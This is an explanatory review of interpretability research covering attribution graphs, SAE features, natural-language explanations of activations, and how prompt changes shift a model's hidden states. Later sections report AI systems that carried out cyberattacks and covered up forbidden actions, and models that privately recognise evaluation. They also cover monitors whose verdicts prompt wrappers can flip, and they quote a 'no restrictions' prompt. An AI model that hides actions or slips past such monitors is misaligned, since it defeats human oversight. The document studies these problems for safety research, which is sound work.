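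Finally, a classifier gives its answer in one pass, whereas a written diagnosis takes one pass per token. A proof that one token remains the most probable covers a single pass, so each pass would need its own proof. Even that would work only if the software always chose the most probable token. If it draws tokens at random, the guarantee has to cover a probability distribution over a huge number of possible texts. It would also need a formal definition of which texts count as the same answer, since "operator error" and "the night shift made a mistake" can mean the same thing. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt, can be built for real language models, but they provide measurements, not proofs.

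## How can we tell which semantic features a prompt activates?

To make an attribution graph, researchers run the prompt, split the hidden states into features with a trained dictionary, label those features and calculate how strongly they influence one another and the output. They then change some features inside the model to test whether these links are real. Software can do most of this for a few cents per prompt. It is harder to tell how much of the graph comes from the model and how much from the dictionary.

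### From a prompt to a graph

A common test case is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching the answer, Austin, takes two steps (or "hops"), from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the prompt never mentions Texas. If the model takes both steps, some feature for Texas should be active.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran the whole procedure on 100 questions of this kind with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used transcoders to break its computation into features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features. These features therefore describe what the layer did, unlike an SAE's, which describe what a hidden state contains.

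To label a feature, Patel and colleagues gave a language model five texts that strongly activated the feature, along with the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. These tokens help distinguish a feature that responds to mentions of Austin from one that makes "Austin" a more likely output.

The links are derivatives. In the notation of Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the link from feature $i$ to a feature $j$ at a later layer is

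$$W_{ji} = \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $p_j$ is the score that determines how active feature $j$ will be. If a Texas feature has activity 4 and its link to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the graph predicts that switching off Texas will lower the "say Austin" score by 2. The derivatives hold only near the prompt in question, so every prompt needs its own graph.

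A complete graph is far too large to read, so software removes the features with the least influence on the output. Strict pruning left 42 features in the Dallas graph. Many of these mean nearly the same thing, so researchers sort them into groups called supernodes, which can take one to two hours per graph by hand. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the features using their descriptions. It proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and then merged or dropped groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

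In 97 of the 100 graphs, the pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, the right features were present but the pipeline had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph didn't contain them. When Patel and colleagues set one of these supernodes to zero, the probability of the correct capital fell. When they doubled it, the probability rose, including on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong. So Gemma had apparently represented the right state or country for some of the questions it got wrong, but then failed at the second hop.

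The score of 97 is for finding something the researchers already knew to look for. To test the method without that help, they ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate the graphs for interest, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth presenting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although nothing in the text mentioned water. Gemma continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it represented a river internally before naming one. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found.

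Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline's groups with human ones on 15 reference graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. When the groups were of similar size, it succeeded 81% of the time for the pipeline's groups and 67% for the human ones. This shows that the descriptions fit the groups. But a group can have a clear description and still have no effect on the answer, so the interventions are much better evidence.

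### A feature for reasoning mode

Features can also represent something the model does, which is more interesting than Texas features being active on a question about Texas. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) searches for the internal signal that makes this work.

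They took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and ran each one with a prompt for a direct answer and again with a chain-of-thought prompt. An SAE at one layer gave the active features at the moment the model produced its first output token. For each feature $k$, they compared the average activity $\mu_k$ under the two prompts:

$$\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{chain of thought}) - \mu_k(\text{direct}).$$

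The features with the largest differences in either direction became candidates. Some of these might only detect the words "step by step", so He and colleagues boosted each candidate on its own under the direct prompt and kept those that consistently helped. They settled on these features before moving to the test questions.

To boost a feature, they raised its score in the SAE by a multiple of its typical size, decoded the feature list with and without the change, and added only the difference to the hidden state. Replacing the whole hidden state with the SAE's copy would have introduced the copy's errors. They did this only at the first output token, then let the model continue by itself. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

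| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, feature boosted | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

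These effects are very large for a single boost at one token. The boosted models also wrote much more, so the feature seems to make a model start working through the problem in writing. This happened in the Qwen models even though their prompts contained a control token meant to turn thinking off.

On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, boosting the feature changed accuracy by between −9 and +3 percentage points. He and colleagues suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, since chain-of-thought prompts didn't help there either. But the two Qwen models' chain-of-thought answers averaged 508 and 510 tokens with hardly any variation, and their accuracy was 16% and 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A length limit of about 512 tokens seems to have cut many answers off. If so, the GPQA results are weak evidence about the feature's effect,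 and the same limit may have lowered the Qwen models' chain-of-thought scores on GSM8K.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, prompts with wordings as different as "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think" all activated the feature, in some cases more strongly than asking for step-by-step reasoning. Stronger activation didn't bring higher accuracy, so He and colleagues describe the feature as a signal of reasoning mode rather than correctness.

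Another prompt imitated reasoning. It asked the model to restate the problem in steps, using words like "First" and "Therefore", but to do no calculation and then answer directly. This activated the feature even less than the ordinary direct prompt did, so the feature doesn't just respond to a request for long text written in steps. But the imitation prompt also explicitly told the model not to reason. The result therefore fits a feature that represents "I have been asked to work this out" about as well as it fits one that takes part in the reasoning.

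Suppressing features gives some evidence for the stronger reading. He et al. removed the contributions of the top 25 reasoning-related features from Qwen3-4B throughout a chain-of-thought run. Accuracy fell from 61% to 12% on GSM8K and from 99% to 63% on a logic task, though the model still produced what looked like reasoning, at about the same length. Some of the drop may be general damage, because removing 25 features at every token is a much blunter intervention than boosting one feature once.

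Which features counted as "reasoning features" also depended on the questions used to find them. When He and colleagues repeated the search with three benchmarks, each produced a list of 25 candidates, and any two lists shared only about 4 to 11 features. Still, features found with GPQA improved performance on the other two benchmarks.

### Features that miss a paraphrase

A feature's label is based on texts where the feature was active, so it doesn't show which texts should have activated the feature but didn't. This matters whenever someone draws a conclusion from a feature's absence. Suppose an SAE feature labelled "wrongly installed part" is inactive while the summarising call processes page 31 of the plant's incident report. The model may have failed to recognise that the valve was wrongly installed, or the feature may just not respond to the way the maintenance log is written.

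In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 activating texts, had it write ten new ones with the same property, and counted how many activated the feature. They did not use written labels, because a bad label could by itself produce a low score.

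Most features had high sensitivity. In a family of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. Larger dictionaries were also less sensitive in the other SAE designs. The features with low sensitivity are worrying because they are hard to spot. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, but 82 of them had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Human judges compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable". They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts.

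These averages are probably better than they would be across all features, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were very rare or that needed more than a few words of context. This removed 51% of the features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the largest.

One known cause is absorption. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, training can favour using only the algebra feature on algebra texts, because that keeps fewer features active. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on those texts, even though they fit its label.

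Another cause is the cutoff in TopK SAEs, a popular type that scores every feature and keeps only the $k$ highest. A feature just above the cutoff can disappear when a small change in wording raises another feature's score above its own, even if its own score hardly changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing text given to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Rewording the text removed 94% of the features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

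The loss of sensitivity was mostly in rare features, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.50, even though the SAE reconstructed the hidden states more accurately. Changing the size of the dictionary made almost no difference. Both findings conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries lower sensitivity and that having more features active at once raises it. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict, but it isn't clear which do. Huang and colleagues used dictionaries of at most 12,288 features, looked separately at rare ones, and rewrote the same content, whereas Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features they kept and generated new content with the same property.

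Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by penalising the SAE during training when a feature that was active on a text ranked below its close competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by about nine percentage points on new texts and had little effect on the accuracy of the copies. However, many rare features would still drop out.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

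The same cutoff causes problems for attribution graphs, which predict how the activity of the features active on a prompt will change after an intervention. The prediction assumes that the set of active features stays the same.

Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and features A, B and C score 5, 3 and 2.9. A and B are active, and C is set to zero. An intervention at an earlier layer then lowers B's score to 2.8 and raises C's to 3. The graph predicts activities of 5, 2.8 and 0, but the actual activities are 5, 0 and 3. Score changes of only 0.2 and 0.1 moved B's activity from 3 to 0 and C's from 0 to 3.

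Li measured how common this is in public TopK SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Switching off one feature changed the list of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the list made up 73% to 84% of the total change, measured by squared size.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, is simple. If $z$ is the list of activities before the intervention, $p$ the list of scores and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted change in the scores, the two graphs predict

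$$\hat z^{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat z^{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p}),$$

where $P$ sets the change to zero for every feature that was not active before. The margin graph updates all the scores, including those of inactive features, and then chooses the top $k$ again. In the example above it gets the right answer. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, it cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

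The margin graph predicted the features more accurately but was worse at predicting the model's output. Li used the predicted features to forecast how an intervention would change the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, almost twice the standard graph's 0.146 and higher than the 0.237 that came from predicting no change at all.

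The reason is that the part of the hidden state the SAE fails to copy also changes. On the public TopK pairs, the features that enter or leave typically change the SAE's version of the hidden state 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's real hidden state changes. The change in the uncopied part cancels this excess, but Li's test held that part fixed, so the excess stayed in the prediction. The excess seems to come from the SAE's cutoff and to have no counterpart in the model.

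This result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs on a tiny model, and the problem depends heavily on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, features don't compete to be active, and each feature's activity grows smoothly from zero. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 on a pair of ReLU SAEs. Li also notes that anyone who only wants to know which features an intervention changes can usually rerun the model, which was faster than building the margin graph in the timing test on a data-centre GPU.

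Errors also build up over layers. When Li predicted features two layers ahead and converted the prediction into features at the layer in between, the error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Passing the change through both layers without converting it gave an error of 0.053. Attribution graphs are attractive because they show intermediate steps as features, but in this case converting the intermediate step into features made the prediction much worse.

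### Different dictionaries, different units

Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states often learn different features, so the features depend partly on the training run and not only on the model. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models from several random starting points and counted a feature as recurring if another run had learned a direction close to it. About half of all features recurred.

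In several models, the features that mattered most to the model's predictions were less likely than others to recur in another run. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that many models produce in a few entries of the hidden state, especially at the start of a text. These values have little to do with meaning, and they seem to give attention heads a place to direct attention when nothing else in the text is relevant. They are so large that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation in the hidden states.

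A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many equally good ways. If the direction points east, one dictionary might learn a single feature for east, while another might learn one for north-east and one for south-east, whose northward and southward parts cancel. Removing the south-east feature from the second dictionary leaves a large northward part that the model never had. The model's predictions then get much worse, which makes the feature look important, but only because it was cancelling part of the north-east feature.

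Massive activations also distort the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variation it reproduces. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs reproduced 99.96% of the variation overall, but nearly all of that variation lay along the one dominant direction. They missed 33% of the rest, which is where the meaning of the text would be.

This problem has a fairly good fix. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Penalising large activities, as ReLU SAEs already do, also worked well. The Gemma-2 models, including the one in the capital-city experiment, didn't have the problem. Even after the fix, only 44–68% of all features recurred, so massive activations explain the strange results at the top of the ranking but not the general disagreement between dictionaries.

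Some researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have concluded that it would be better not to use dictionaries. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) returned to the neurons in a model's MLP layers and found them "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Some neurons have more than one role, such as one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them did.

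Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a result about an image model doesn't show that the same is true of language models. Neurons have the clear advantage of being part of the model, so two research groups that study the same model will study the same units. But those units may not be the most useful ones for explaining the model's behaviour.

### What SAEs are still good for

Despite these problems, the reasoning experiment is a good argument for SAE features. He and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that needs no SAE, which is to take the average difference between the hidden states under the two prompts and add it to the model. On GSM8K, the simpler method raised LLaMA-3.1-8B to 68%, close to the SAE feature's 73%. But Gemma-3-4B reached only 16% with the simpler method, compared with 74% with the SAE feature, and Qwen3-4B didn't improve at all with the simpler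 method. The average difference mixes reasoning with everything else that distinguishes the two prompts, and the SAE apparently separated out the useful part.

Anthropic's researchers also use SAEs in safety investigations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the usual process. Investigators find a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly, look for important features that were active in it, such as those for distress or awareness of being evaluated, and then use them to search other transcripts or build attribution graphs. The features only have to be useful for finding leads, which investigators can check in other ways. They don't have to be the model's true units of thought, though unreliable ones will waste some time or miss some cases.

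According to Der and colleagues, the main practical difficulty is that even a short transcript can have thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They averaged the hidden states over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Another language model, acting as a judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were worse for picking out one turn from ten (74%, against 95% for the ordinary features), because averaging loses the specific words.

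### Translating hidden states into text

A dictionary can only report the features it contains, and someone still has to make sense of a long list of them. Another approach is to train a model to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a text $T$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the hidden state:

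$$h \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ }\; T \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\; \hat h.$$

The researchers train the two together by reinforcement learning to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. This is the same idea as an SAE, except that the hidden state is reconstructed from written text instead of a short list of features. The training doesn't require correct descriptions of hidden states, which nobody has.

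This training doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. A good reconstruction shows only that the text carries information about the hidden state in a form the reconstructor can use. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can write plausible explanations even when they are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, so they checked the texts in other ways. Across three Claude models, the explanations became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the context only hinted at it. The team also compared individual findings with the results of other interpretability methods and of changing the prompt.

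The most practical test was an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The explanations pointed to cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to these explanations. These results are good evidence that the explanations help find problems, but weaker evidence for any single sentence in them, which might be made up even if it sounds confident.

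A more limited tool, the Jacobian lens, outputs single words instead of sentences. It uses derivatives, averaged over many token positions, to convert a middle layer's hidden state into the concepts it represents. On the Dallas prompt, we would hope to read "Texas" at a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting hidden states into clusters, calculating the derivatives for each cluster, and giving little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. In their tests, the new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

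These methods have become more popular as two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how those components interact, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

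Lindsey considers that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states directly. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A model's written reasoning may become less useful for this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

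## What changes inside the model when the prompt changes?

A monitor that inspects hidden states has to work on prompts its developers never tried. Explanations have the same problem, because an attribution graph describes one prompt and the next user will word the request differently. Several studies from 2026 measured how much a model's internal activity changes when the prompt does. Putting a label or an extra sentence in front of a request can switch off almost half of the features active at a given word and switch on about as many others. A new instruction has a more orderly effect, mostly shifting the hidden states of all texts by the same amount in the same direction. A smaller, more complicated part of the change rearranges those states relative to one another to suit the new task.

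### The same request, presented differently

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 short prompts in six ways and recorded how the SAE features responded. One of the prompts was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

| Change | Example | Relative size of response | Active features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | "The office window was closed before lunch." comes first | 1.47 | 38% |
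| Distracting context | "Ignore the unrelated note that the answer may involve bicycles." comes first | 1.34 | 36% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" comes first | 1.20 | 39% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" comes first | 1.16 | 38% |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.53 | 69% |
| Word swap | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.31 | 78% |

Every reading was taken at the last token of a phrase that all versions of the prompt shared, so any difference came from the rest of the prompt. The last column gives the features active in both versions as a share of those active in at least one.

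Some of these changes are flukes. A feature may become more active after one irrelevant sentence and less active after another. The redistribution sensitivity score (RSS) is a procedure for finding the features that respond strongly and in the same way each time. It starts with the change in activity of each feature $f$ between the original prompt $x_0$ and a variant $x_v$, and with the average size of that change over the set $V$ of variants:

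$$\delta_{v,f} = a_f(x_v) - a_f(x_0), \qquad h_f = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V} |\delta_{v,f}|.$$

The 400 features with the largest $h_f$ become candidates. The next step counts how many of the $n$ variants raised the feature's activity (call this number $u$) and how many lowered it ($d$), ignoring changes too small to matter. This gives a recurrence rate and a consistency rate:

$$r_f = \frac{u+d}{n}, \qquad c_f = \frac{\max(u,d)}{u+d}.$$

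Both must be at least 0.8. Of the features that pass, RSS keeps the 20 with the largest average change, or all of them if fewer than 20 pass.

Suppose we put five different irrelevant sentences in front of a question about the pump, and two features respond as follows:

| | Activity without the sentence | Activity with each of the five | $h_f$ | $r_f$ | $c_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 4, 3, 5, 1, 4 | 2.4 | 4/5 | 4/4 |
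| Feature B | 7 | 13, 2, 11, 1, 12 | 5.2 | 5/5 | 3/5 |

Feature B changes more than twice as much as A, but it goes up three times and down twice, so its consistency is only 0.6 and RSS rejects it. Feature A passes. With five variants, the two thresholds together require at least four changes in the same direction. The final step is to check whether A goes up again on new variants. If it does on nine out of ten, its held-out direction rate is 0.9.

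Mei and Ma ran this on 27 SAEs from eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each kind of change had five templates with three versions each, and they used the average change for each template as one observation. The third column of the table of changes gives the average $h_f$ of the selected features, scaled so that the six kinds of change average 1. Added context and wrappers had a larger effect than local edits in all 27 SAEs, and for all 1,000 prompts when averaged over the SAEs.

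Adding a sentence unsurprisingly has more effect than adding a comma, but the size of the internal response is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Format wrappers had almost four times the effect of word swaps, even though "Prompt:" adds nothing to the request and swapping in "Olivia" changes who bought the tickets. In Pythia-70M, most of the response to added context came through attention. When Mei and Ma stopped the later tokens from attending to the added text, the response fell to 5–10% of its original size.

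The selected features moved in the expected direction on 95.2% of held-out variants, compared with 75.8% for random features from the same 400 candidates. The random rate is high because the candidates all change a lot. These held-out variants used the same templates as the selection. When Mei and Ma held out a whole template, the selected features' rate fell to between 85% and 89%, so some of the persistence comes from testing on similar wording.

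Some features are less sensitive to presentation. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for features that distinguish high from low levels of a personality trait in 500 pairs of descriptions. Their feature for conscientiousness was active on 347 of the high descriptions and 31 of the low ones. After they rewrote the descriptions with different words and sentence structure, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature was less stable, with its count falling from 322 to 252 on the high descriptions and rising from 48 to 101 on the low ones.

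To find out whether redistribution matters to anything that uses the features, Mei and Ma trained two linear classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One took SAE features from Gemma-3-4B as input, the other from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained them on unaltered prompts and then froze the weights $w_f$. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so any change in the score $z$ splits exactly into contributions from single features:

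$$z(x_v) - z(x_0) = \sum_f w_f\,\tilde\delta_{v,f},$$

where $\tilde\delta$ is the change in activity divided by the feature's usual size. A feature with weight 2 that changes by 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with weight 0.5 that changes by 1 contributes 0.5. The features with the largest weights are therefore not always the ones that matter. On average, features selected by RSS contributed 0.240 in Gemma and 0.370 in Llama, about twice as much as the features with the largest weights (0.110 and 0.188).

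Changing how the prompt was presented reversed 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the kind of change. Resetting the selected features to their original values corrected about 72% of the errors on altered prompts. But the overall size of the redistribution hardly predicted how far the score would move towards the wrong answer (correlations of 0.12 and −0.03), because large contributions can cancel each other out or push the score away from the decision threshold.

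The researchers attached these classifiers to the models as separate readouts. Neither model uses them when it writes an answer, and resetting the features changed only the classifier's input. The results are a warning to anyone who builds a monitor on SAE features, but they don't show that a comma or a wrapper makes a model more willing to help with a harmful request.

### The same text under a different instruction

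In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied how a language model's hidden states change when the text stays the same but the question changes. In one of their six datasets, they gave models 1,920 short stories, each once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" For each story, they recorded the hidden state under each question at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. They then looked for a single formula that turns the first state into the second for every story. If such a formula exists, changing the question has roughly the same effect on the hidden state whatever the story is about.

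They fitted five kinds of formula, each including the previous ones as special cases. Here $x$ is the hidden state under the first question, written as a row of numbers.

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | Moves every state by the same amount |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | $b + c\,(x-a)\,Q$ | Rotates or reflects, and enlarges or shrinks everything equally |
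| Axis-wise scaling | $b + (x-a)\,QD$ | Stretches each coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine map | $b + (x-a)\,M$ | Mixes coordinates with one another |
| Nonlinear map | $b + g(x-a)$ | Bends the space, using a small neural network $g$ |

Three stories in a plane show what the first two maps can and can't do. A joyful story about a career is at $(0,0)$, a joyful story about travel is at $(2,0)$, and an angry story about a career is at $(0,1)$. The horizontal coordinate represents topic and the vertical one represents emotion. The two career stories are 1 apart and the two joyful stories are 2 apart, which suits a question about topic. For a question about emotion, we would want the joyful stories to be closer together than the career stories.

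A translation by $(3,1)$ moves the stories to $(3,1)$, $(5,1)$ and $(3,2)$ and leaves the distances between them unchanged. If we rotate the points by a quarter turn and double their coordinates before translating them, they end up at $(3,1)$, $(3,5)$ and $(1,1)$. The distances are now 2 and 4, but the joyful stories are still twice as far apart as the career stories. No translation, rotation or uniform scaling can change which stories are neighbours.

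Axis-wise scaling can. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by four puts the joyful travel story at $(0.5, 0)$, closer to the joyful career story than the angry one is. This works because topic happens to lie along one coordinate. In a real model single coordinates seldom have such a clear meaning, so suppose that topic and emotion run along the two diagonals instead. The travel story is then at $(1.41, 1.41)$ and the angry one at $(0.71, -0.71)$. However we stretch the two coordinates, the travel story stays exactly twice as far from the first story as the angry one. To shrink only the topic diagonal by a factor of four, we need

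$$(x, y) \mapsto (0.625x - 0.375y,\; -0.375x + 0.625y).$$

Each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, which is what the affine map adds. (The third map also contains a rotation, but Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit that rotation before the stretching, so it doesn't line up topic with a coordinate unless that also gives the best overall match.)

On stories not used to fit the maps, translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. The affine map added the next largest share, followed by the rigid map, while axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added little. This order was the same for all six types of question pair, including pairs that began with an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?" In Llama-3-8B, a map fitted to a reworded version of the emotion question worked almost as well for the original wording, except in the earliest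 layers. But when the researchers applied a map fitted on the stories to passages in different writing styles, the translation explained much less in the deeper layers.

A map fitted to predict hidden states may still miss whatever determines the answer, so Cheng and Kriegeskorte also used patching. They ran a model with the first question, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the map's output, and let the model continue. For comparison, they inserted the real state from the run with the second question. Even the real state doesn't fully recreate the second run, because the other tokens' states still come from the first.

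Scaling each axis separately brought the arrangement of the states only part of the way to what the second question required. The affine map brought it close, and the nonlinear map slightly closer. Translation alone leaves the distances between states unchanged, but it still moved the model's answers substantially toward those for the second question, and each later map moved them closer.

The examples with images show how this can happen. A vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, had to say whether there were people in a picture, and the maps were supposed to make it count them instead. On seven pictures, translation gave the same count as the real state four times, the rigid map six times and the affine map every time. When the original question was "What is 2+2?", translation produced "two" for six of the seven pictures. Applying the same shift to every picture can apparently switch the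 model to counting people, but it can't supply the count, which depends on the picture. Seven pictures only illustrate the point, and in some of the other examples the affine map did no better than the rigid one.

The importance of the affine map suggests that a new instruction changes which properties of a text count toward its similarity to other texts. This evidence is limited because about 1,500 stories can't determine all of an affine map's adjustable values, which number almost 17 million for a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The test on new stories guards against overfitting, but those stories had the same eight emotions and eight topics. Also, the nonlinear map was a fairly small network, so a larger one might have found structure that the affine map misses.

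### System prompts and personas

Developers usually give their instructions in a system prompt, which may assign a role, a format or some rules. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the hidden states of 17 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with and without such prompts. They used 20 system prompts and 100 ordinary questions. For each question and layer, let $X$ contain the hidden states of the question's tokens without the system prompt and $Y$ those with it, one token per row, after subtracting the average row from each. Their measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

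$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the tokens are arranged in the same way relative to one another and gets smaller as the arrangements differ. The depth of a system prompt is the share of layers in which the average similarity falls below 0.95. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

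| Kind of system prompt | Example | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a kindergarten teacher. Explain everything simply." | 50.3% |
| Output format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

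The model mattered as much as the prompt. Average depth across all prompts ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Models with greater depth also produced more varied answers across the 20 prompts (correlation 0.76).

Usama and Chang also trained a linear probe to identify the kind of system prompt from the change in hidden states. It averaged 97.8% accuracy and did well at every layer, including layers where safety prompts barely changed the similarity. They conclude that models encode safety instructions but that the instructions have only a shallow effect on computation, and that this explains why users can so often get around the instructions.

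That conclusion is too strong. The 100 questions covered things like facts, reasoning and creative writing. A safety instruction shouldn't change the answer to a harmless question, but an instruction to speak like a Shakespearean actor changes every answer. A fair comparison would include requests that the model should refuse under the safety prompt.

CKA also misses some changes completely. It stays at exactly 1 if every token's hidden state shifts by the same amount, or if all of them rotate together or grow by the same factor. In the example with the three stories, CKA would therefore stay at 1 under the first two maps, while dividing the topic coordinate by four lowers it to 0.64. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a common shift alone can steer a model's answers. Usama and Chang cite 2024 work that found a single direction controls refusal, so a safety prompt could in principle make a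 model refuse by shifting its hidden states along that direction, and CKA would not detect this. Usama and Chang also tried cosine similarity, which does respond to a common shift, and it had almost no correlation with CKA (0.03).

The prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." produced nearly the same pattern across layers as the restrictive safety prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. This is weaker evidence than it seems for Usama and Chang's inference that both use identical pathways, because CKA measures how much the arrangement changed but not the direction of the change. Opposite changes of similar size could produce the same pattern.

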